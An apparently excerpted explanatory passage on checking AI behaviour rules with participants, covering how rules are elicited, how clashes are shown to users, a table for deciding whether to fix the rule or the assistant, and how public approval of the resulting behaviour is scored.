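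Choices between responses can also miss dangers that rarely arise. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for choosing between responses with general statements other people had written about AI before they used the models in a study. The reasons were mostly about direct and helpful answers, while the statements more often mentioned safety, fairness and tone. People preferred a constitution that combined both sources to one that a model had inferred from choices alone. A team should therefore ask people for general rules as well as judgements of examples, and for their reasons for both.

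### Returning the behaviour to participants

OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants. It says a proper check would mean asking people about each proposed change and how it would affect the model's behaviour.

First, the team chooses which clashes to show the user. Some should be ordinary, while others should involve a conflict between rules, a disagreement among the models that applied the rule, or a difference between the user's original wording and the revised version.

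For half of these clashes, the user writes down what they want before seeing what the assistant would do. This guards against users' tendency to accept whatever the assistant produces. The team then shows the user the action and asks whether it follows the rule and whether they want it. The two answers together suggest what to repair.

| | The user wants this | The user does not want this |
|---|---|---|
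| It follows the rule | Keep the rule | Change the rule |
| It breaks the rule | Add an exception | Correct how the assistant applies the rule |

A single question such as "Is this all right?" would not tell the team whether to fix the rule or the assistant.

After changing the rule, the team should test it on new clashes. A user who accepts the assistant's action in all 30 randomly chosen clashes might still object to up to one in ten similar actions. The team should also repeat a few clashes from the first round to check whether the user's criteria have drifted.

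When the public has voted on the rules, the team can ask some of the original voters whether they approve of the model's behaviour, and score it the same way as the rules. Suppose 90 percent of each opinion group supported a rule, giving it a score of 0.81. If 85 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other approve of the resulting behaviour, the score falls to 0.47. One group may have understood the rule differently.

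People should see written examples of what the rule requires before they see the trained model's responses. If they reject the examples, the rule needs revising. If they accept the examples but reject the responses, the model may not be following the rule, or seeing the responses may have changed what people want (an exposure effect). Asking them whether each response follows the rule helps separate these explanations.
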